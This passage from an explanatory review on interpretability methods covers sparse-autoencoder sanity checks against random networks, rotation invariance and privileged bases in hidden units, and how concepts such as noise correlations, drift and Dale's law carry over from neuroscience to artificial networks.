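More broadly, the paper recommends that researchers treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error, then report the uncertainty and test the result against specific alternatives. This matters because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data. Suppose units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who keeps only A gets the right output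 every time, and so does one who keeps only B. Testing more inputs won't distinguish the two explanations. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation that only A matters.

The experiments to run are obvious in a network this small. The paper acknowledges that finding them in a large network is an open problem. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

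### Descriptions of features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. It was then given passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

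In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, particularly the larger models. In another control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The features of random networks therefore reflect something real, most likely the identity of individual words. If a feature responds only to "table", a description of it can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned.

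Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games. The 2025 result casts doubt on the average description score, but does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

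*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder, and its random control was much cleaner. The procedure found none of 175 features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random version of Mistral 7B. The control used only one set of random weights per model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoder itself had learned anything, beginning with artificial data whose features they knew. They represented 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the autoencoders to match both numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9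 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

This test is demanding because the compressed-sensing formula K log(N/K), from the discussion of sparse codes, gives about 100 for these numbers, the same as the number of dimensions. But it can be passed, since TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. In that case the other three designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

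Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted, using real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In some restricted autoencoders, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned when to activate each feature. In others, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. The two rows below come from different autoencoder designs.

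| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

Descriptions of the features were almost as accurate for the near-random directions (0.88) as for the trained ones (0.90). When a probe could use only one feature to identify a concept, fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 in one setting, probably because some of the 73,728 features matched a concept by luck.

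The autoencoders with near-random directions could still have learned a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. In a layer of 2,304 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The fully fixed directions also did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The single-feature probing result is more damaging, because the fixed directions did just as well on that test.

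Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders as such. On at least one evaluation, autoencoders with fixed random directions performed markedly worse than trained ones. In that test, which Shi and colleagues describe, researchers use a few features to control how a model works out who receives something in a sentence.

Testing random directions can also show that a real finding has been wrongly explained. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect how further training on example answers had changed a language model. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's 32,768 learned directions with random ones, they detected the change about as clearly. They kept the finding but did not call it a signature of the autoencoder's features. They tried only one random set, so they don't claim that every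 such set would work.

### Controls for a study of unit groups

A researcher who claims that training has produced a meaningful group of units needs to repeat the whole analysis, including any clustering or autoencoder training, on untrained copies of the network. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, also compares each network with others trained on different equations. A group that also appears in those networks may be a general product of training and have little to do with the particular equation.

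Shuffling the labels is often too weak a control. In *PhysSAE*, both the physical quantities and the networks' activations change smoothly across space and time, so they can correlate by chance. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, and every quantity *PhysSAE* tested passed the shuffle control easily. A better control keeps the smoothness and breaks only the relation being tested, as circular shifts do for spikes.

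The researcher also needs to compare the group with random groups of the same size, from the same layers and with similar activity. For single sparse features, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses random directions and, in another run, controls that are active as often as the features. It also trains the autoencoder on one set of texts, selects features on another and tests them on a third. A researcher who tests many groups needs to adjust the threshold for the number of tests.

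A method that never finds anything would pass all of these controls, so it also needs to be tested on artificial data containing groups with known members, to count how many groups it recovers. The artificial data should have about as many units as the real layer, and the groups should overlap and vary in frequency as real ones might, because results on easier data can be too optimistic. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, TopK recovered almost every feature when all were equally common, but fewer than half when some were much more common than others.

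To show that a network uses a group, and not merely that the group is present, a researcher has to ablate it and compare the effect with that of ablating the same matched random groups. To support a claim about a type of network rather than one trained copy, the researcher has to test several copies trained from different random starting weights. Hu and colleagues treat what stays the same across such copies as a separate question from what a group does in one of them. The corresponding group in another copy will usually consist of different units, so the researcher has to match groups by what activates them and what removing them does.

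## Where hidden units differ from neurons

Even a carefully controlled method can mislead if it relies on a property that neurons have and hidden units lack. A neuron is a physical cell that has its own connections and consumes energy, whereas a hidden unit may be only one coordinate of an activation space. Researchers can sometimes choose other coordinates for that space without changing what the network computes.

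### Rotating a layer's activations

Suppose unit 1 responds only to stimulus A and unit 2 only to stimulus B. The activations are then (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The table shows what happens if we rotate both points 45 degrees around the origin.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations for B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance between A and B | 1.41 | 1.41 |
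| Weights of a linear decoder | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Decoder's output for A and B | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The rotation leaves the distance unchanged, and a decoder with new weights gives the same answers. But unit 2 now responds equally to both stimuli, so it is no longer selective. Unit 1 still distinguishes them, with a positive activation for A and a negative one for B. Before the rotation, both units score 1 on the selectivity index that Leavitt and Morcos used. Afterwards, unit 2 scores 0, and the index is undefined for unit 1 because its denominator is zero.

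Representational similarity analysis, linear probes and principal component analysis therefore give equivalent results before and after a rotation. The results of unit-by-unit methods (tuning curves, top examples for single units, localizers and single-unit ablation) depend on the choice of axes, so they are arbitrary if the axes are.

Bordelon, Pehlevan and Serre (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, rotated a real population code on a computer. The data came from about 20,000 neurons in mouse V1, recorded while the mouse saw stripes at different orientations. The rotated "neurons" had quite different tuning curves, but a linear readout learned equally well from either version. This is because what the readout learns depends only on how similar the population's responses to each pair of stimuli are:

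K(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ rᵢ(s) rᵢ(s′)

A rotation leaves all these similarities unchanged. But a mouse could not use every rotated code, because neurons can't fire at negative rates. In the two-unit example, we could avoid the negative value by raising unit 1's baseline by 0.71. The responses would then be (1.41, 0.71) and (0, 0.71), which raises the total activity from 2 to 2.83. Bordelon and colleagues found a similar difference in the recordings, where the real code used less total activity than other codes that would support the same learning. The choice of axes can therefore matter to a brain even when it makes no difference to a decoder. In an artificial network, large activations have no such disadvantage unless training penalises them.

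### When a unit's axis has special standing

In a network without nonlinear steps, the next layer can always undo a rotation by applying the inverse rotation to its weights. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately can prevent this. Suppose we rotate the totals in the example before they pass through a ReLU. Stimulus B, at (−0.71, 0.71), becomes (0, 0.71). A mixture of one quarter A and three quarters B starts at (0.25, 0.75), rotates to (−0.35, 0.71), and also becomes (0, 0.71). No later layer can then distinguish B from the mixture, although one could without the rotation.

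Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether training could repair the damage caused by rotating a layer. They took an image network with 92 per cent accuracy, randomly rotated the summed inputs to its first-layer units, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. The retrained network made many more errors than the original, about as many as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. The axes defined by the original network's units were therefore not interchangeable with random ones.

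This doesn't mean that only one set of axes works. To find out whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes, researchers have to match units between the networks. Pairing each unit with the most similar unit in the other network favours large networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two networks of three units and a third network of six that contains copies of both. Each small network matches the large one perfectly, even though the two small ones are uncorrelated. Their method gives every unit in a network the same total weight, which can be split among several partners, so each small network scores only 0.5 against the large one.

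Khosla and Williams compared image networks while gradually rotating one network's activations. The match was best with the original axes and declined steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. This was also true of networks with different designs or training images. However, Brown and colleagues found that correlations between matched units in separately trained networks hardly changed as the networks became wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

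These results are compatible because the two teams used different baselines. The axes of trained networks agree better than randomly rotated axes would, but far from perfectly. A claim about unit 221 in one copy of a network therefore may not hold for any unit in another. Researchers can make copies more comparable by giving them the same frozen early layers. Brown and colleagues found that sharing only the first two blocks of layers significantly increased the correlation between units in the rest of the network.

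Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under some conditions the axes have to agree. They consider two networks whose activations are related by a linear map (plus a constant) in two adjacent layers. A ReLU's output has a kink where its total crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information can neither remove a kink nor create one, so the kinks in one network must line up with those in the other. This applies only to units that the network uses, meaning that their totals cross zero and they have nonzero outgoing weights. If a task can't be solved with fewer than m such units in a layer of d units, then

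share of units with a matching axis ≥ m/d

If a task needs at least 60 units, at least 60 per cent of the axes must match in a layer of 100 units, but the guarantee falls to 6 per cent in a layer of 1,000. The theorem gives a reason to expect shared axes in networks with few spare units, but guarantees little for very wide ones. Nobody knows the minimum number of units, m, for most realistic tasks.

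Brains also appear to have preferred axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes limit the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also makes the wiring argument, noting that a brain area can't send every neuron's output to every other area. A linear probe, by contrast, can use every unit in a layer.

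A preferred axis need not correspond to a single variable. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* discusses neurons that respond to a weighted sum of two variables, such as the orientation and contrast of a pattern. If all the neurons use the same ratio of weights, the population has a preferred axis even though every neuron has mixed selectivity. The population has no preferred axis if the ratios vary freely from neuron to neuron. Similarly, a hidden unit's axis can be preferred without being easy to interpret.

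### The running sum in a transformer

A transformer passes a running sum, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads the sum through one set of weights and adds its own output through another. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted these weights to match, the model would compute the same function. The stream's individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning, and a feature of strength 1 should spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, each would typically have a magnitude of about 1/√1,280, or 0.03.

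Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates instead had values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the kurtosis of the activations at each token, which shows how much a few extreme values dominate:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (variance)²

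If the features point in random directions, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a single coordinate out of 1,280 held all the activity, the kurtosis would be nearly 1,280. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so something had favoured the original coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues ruled out the model's normalisation step as the cause of the outliers, which remained after the step was changed to treat all rotated coordinates alike. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model barely affected its predictions. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as ordinary ones, yet their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. Transformers therefore don't need special coordinates in the stream. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the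 method that adjusts the weights during most language model training.

Adam scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves in proportion to (3, 4), but Adam's first step is about equal for both weights, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Unlike gradient descent, Adam therefore moves in a direction that depends on the coordinates. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that, in a model with 12 million parameters, the residual stream no longer had preferred coordinates when gradient descent replaced Adam.

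Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found the same dependence inside attention heads. A head compares tokens by the dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, so rotating both sets together doesn't change the comparisons. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from tiny numerical differences, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the heads' comparisons differed by 56 per cent.

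An outlier in the residual stream may therefore be a by-product of training rather than a unit with special meaning. Before interpreting a coordinate, researchers can compare it with random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT. They can also use *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which tests whether activations cluster around the units' axes. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tried to calculate better coordinates from the network's computations, but these hardly made language models easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder can learn directions anywhere in the stream, so it doesn't assume that the existing coordinates are meaningful, but the directions it finds need their own checks.

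### Sign and the meaning of "active"

Spike counts cannot go below zero, even when a stimulus suppresses a neuron below its baseline, but many units can have negative activations. GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, can go down to about −0.17, and a coordinate of the residual stream has no fixed lower limit. Reasonable definitions of "active together" can therefore give different results, for example when one unit has a mean activation of 0 and another has a mean of 5.

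| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both above zero | Both above their means | Both on the same side of their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | −1 | 6 | No | No | No |

For a ReLU unit, "above zero" is a natural choice, because a unit at zero sends nothing to the next layer. For a tanh unit, an activation of −0.9 affects the next layer as strongly as 0.9. Its sign is also arbitrary, since flipping the signs of its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The sign of a residual stream coordinate is arbitrary too. For these units, a search for the highest activations covers only one end of a scale whose other end may be just as meaningful, so it helps to search the lowest activations as well. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual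 cortical neurons* notes that DINO, an image network trained without labels, has axes with opposite concepts at their two ends.

Some methods work only on non-negative data. Non-negative matrix factorisation, for example, describes activity as a sum of parts that never cancel. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* shows in simulations that the components from a sparse version of this method change when the tuning axes rotate, while principal components stay the same after correction for the rotation. The sparse version is therefore useful for studying axes. If a unit's activation h can be negative, researchers can apply the method by splitting the unit into a positive part, max(0, h), and a negative part, max(0, −h). They then have to decide whether the two parts count as one unit or two.

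Researchers can also constrain values to be non-negative during training. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compared networks with neurons in MSTd, a brain area that responds to the visual motion caused by one's own movement. Networks with the constraint tended to have units with one preferred direction of rotation, as the neurons did, while networks without it often had units with several. Allowing negative values can therefore change the tuning curves that researchers compare with the brain.

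### Noise that neurons share

Some of the variation in neurons' responses to a repeated stimulus is common to many neurons. Researchers call the resulting correlations noise correlations. They can help or harm a population code, which a standard measure called Fisher information makes precise. Let f′ list how steeply each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. For bell-curve noise that doesn't depend on the stimulus,

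I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

No unbiased estimate of the stimulus can have a standard deviation below 1/√I. For example, two neurons could each have a noise variance of 1 and a slope of size 1.

| Noise correlation | Slopes | Fisher information | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same or opposite signs | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Same sign | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | Opposite signs | 4 | 0.50 |

If the slopes have the same sign, the useful signal is the sum of the responses. It changes by 2 when the stimulus changes by 1, but the shared noise raises its variance to 3, so the information is 2²/3 ≈ 1.33. If the slopes have opposite signs, the useful signal is the difference between the responses. It also changes by 2, but much of the shared noise cancels, leaving a variance of 1, so the information is 2²/1 = 4.

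The effect can be much larger in a big population. One hundred neurons with slopes of 1 and independent noise have a Fisher information of 100. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.5, the information falls to 1.98, and adding more such neurons would never raise it above 2. Researchers who record neurons one at a time and combine the results can therefore badly misjudge how much information the population carries.

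### Information in layers without noise

Most trained networks are deterministic when run. Even a chatbot that chooses its words at random has the same activations whenever it processes the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences. Σ is then zero and has no inverse. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the Fisher information grows without limit for any unit whose activation changes with the stimulus. Units with slopes of 0.001 and 1,000 both end up with infinite information, so the measure can't compare them.

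What a deterministic layer "encodes" depends on the kind of decoder allowed. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.3702, where the first two decimal digits give an object's position and the next two its colour. A decoder that can separate the digits recovers both perfectly. A linear decoder recovers the position well but almost nothing about the colour. If a neuron used this code, noise of only a few hundredths would hide the colour from every decoder. A result about a deterministic network therefore has to name the kind of decoder, as in "a linear decoder can read position from this layer".

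Researchers can make up for a network's lack of noise by adding some, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that they can add as much or as little as they like. But the amount and pattern of noise can determine the result of the analysis. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights and biases of a ReLU layer by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but if we add the same noise to the layer's units before and after this change, the Fisher information is 100 times as high after it. Lindsay expects the choice of noise to strongly affect studies of noise correlations, and adds that the results would be hard to interpret because the network works without the noise.

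Noise throughout training is more informative because the weights can adapt to it, but it also produces a different network. As with Bayesian decoders, researchers can instead let Σ describe variation between inputs of the same kind, such as photographs of different cats. The formula then measures how well a linear decoder can distinguish cats from dogs despite that variation. This is useful to know about a network, but it is different from how reliably a neuron responds to a repeated stimulus.

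The comparison is also difficult because variability in the brain may not be just error. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, some findings suggest that neurons perform probabilistic inference, which could make their spikes differ between identical experiments. If so, averaging over repeated presentations of the same stimulus would discard part of what the neurons compute.

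### Timing

A neuron can carry information in the timing of its spikes as well as their number. Three spikes soon after a stimulus and three spikes much later give the same count, but might mean different things. A hidden unit in an ordinary network produces one number per input, or one per token in a language model, so it has no timing within that step. It also lacks the rhythms that synchronise groups of neurons. Lindsay lists oscillations and local field potentials (slow voltage changes that reflect many cells at once) among the phenomena that would be hard to study properly in artificial networks.

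Some analyses can use layers or token positions in place of time, but neither is a close substitute. Unit 7 in one feedforward layer is a different unit from unit 7 in the next, so we can't follow one unit across layers as we would follow a neuron over time. A coordinate of the residual stream does persist between layers, but it may be no more meaningful than any other direction in that space.

Token positions have an order, so a researcher could look for units that are active a fixed number of tokens apart, as Russo and Durstewitz looked for neurons that fire at a fixed delay. One unit might respond to "not" and another to the adjective it negates. If each word is one token, their activations would be one token apart in "not good" but three apart in "not a very good". The lag therefore depends on the wording of the text, whereas a lag between neurons can reflect how long signals take to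 travel. Spiking networks are more like biological ones because their ensembles have real sequences of spikes, though their time steps need not correspond to milliseconds.

### Recording some cells or all units

Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of the cells in an area. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1*, for example, used recordings of hundreds of neurons at a time. The missing cells matter most for methods that look for groups. Suppose 20 neurons in an area of 10,000 form an assembly, and researchers record 300 neurons at random. They would record 0.6 of its members on average, and the chance of recording at least two, the minimum needed to detect joint activity, is only about 12 per cent. Two recorded neurons may also be correlated because an unrecorded neuron drives both.

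A small sample does less harm to decoding if the information is spread across many neurons. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, explain that a few measurements are enough when activity varies along only a few directions and each direction involves many neurons. They also describe evidence that these directions reflect how the brain works. In a 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues, animals using a brain–machine interface could adapt to a new decoder if it required activity patterns within the population's usual few directions, but not if it required patterns outside them. Sampling is a bigger problem if a small group of neurons carries the information. *Neural population coding* discusses reports of such groups and notes that they may seem at odds with the benefits of mixed selectivity across a large population.

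Researchers can record every unit and weight in an artificial network, and can often see every training example. If they don't find a group of units they expected, unrecorded units can't be the reason, although researchers still have to choose which inputs to test. Lindsay sees being able to record every unit as a useful constraint, because neuroscientists sometimes attribute puzzling results to inputs from brain areas they did not record.

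### Drift and changing roles

In many brain areas, neurons' tuning changes over days or weeks, even when behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues tracked neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for weeks while the mice performed a familiar maze task. Many of the neurons changed their responses, although the mice still performed well.

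Drift can make an old decoder fail. If the 45-degree rotation in the earlier example happened overnight, the old decoder, with weights of 1 and −1, would give 0 for A and −1.41 for B. It could no longer classify A, but a newly fitted decoder would work perfectly. The rotation would not change the distances between responses, so representational similarity analysis would show a stable code. Barrett and colleagues suggest using canonical correlation analysis to study consistency over time. This method finds the weighted sums of activity in two recordings that correlate most strongly, so it can identify the same code after it has moved to other directions.

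A trained network with fixed weights does not drift, so a unit gives the same response to an input next year as it does today. Researchers can therefore safely reuse old probes and feature descriptions. If the developer trains the model further, a unit or direction may take on a different role. Researchers then need to repeat their tests on the new version, much as neuroscientists refit a decoder on a new day.

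A neuron's role can change within minutes too. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that a circuit can perform different functions depending on chemicals called neuromodulators. A hidden unit can also respond differently in different contexts, but in a network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier inputs, the current input determines the unit's response. Context is therefore easier to control in such a network than in an animal, whose alertness or thirst may change without the experimenter's knowledge.

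### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

Most neurons in the cortex either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit them all, a regularity neuroscientists call Dale's law. A hidden unit usually has both positive and negative outgoing weights. A unit with weights of 2 and −2 can excite one target and inhibit another, whereas an excitatory neuron would need to inhibit the second target indirectly, by exciting an inhibitory neuron.

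Silencing or stimulating a hidden unit is therefore not equivalent to doing the same to a neuron. Ablating a unit that excites some units and inhibits others removes both effects. In the brain, silencing an inhibitory neuron would remove only the inhibition, and that neuron might also receive input from many other cells. Cell type also lets neuroscientists choose a group before measuring its activity, for example by making only inhibitory neurons sensitive to light. Ordinary hidden units within a layer have no types independent of their weights and activations, so any grouping has to be based on those.

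### Building the differences into networks

Many of these differences apply only to ordinary networks. Researchers have trained networks that spike, obey Dale's law or have several cell types, and they can add noise or make activity sparser. Lindsay argues that a network is a valid test of a method if it meets the method's assumptions, even if it differs from a brain in other respects. Principal component analysis requires only a table of numbers, whereas studying noise correlations requires trial-to-trial noise and studying cell types requires a network with distinct types of unit.

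This is a good reply to the general objection that units aren't neurons, but meeting a method's assumptions doesn't establish what its results mean. The rotated population in mouse V1 is still suitable for tuning curves, but the curves describe axes the researchers chose at random. Adding features to a network also changes what researchers are studying. A result from a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units may help test a method for use on brains, but it isn't evidence about the groups of units in an ordinary language model.

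The brain probably learns partly through local rules, in which a connection changes according to the activity near it, while most artificial networks learn by back-propagation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that local rules might divide functions more cleanly between parts of the brain, making them easier to localise there than in artificial networks. Lindsay treats this kind of possibility as a question for experiments. Researchers could train networks on the same task with either local rules or back-propagation, then check whether localizers and ablation find clearer groups of units in the networks trained with local rules.
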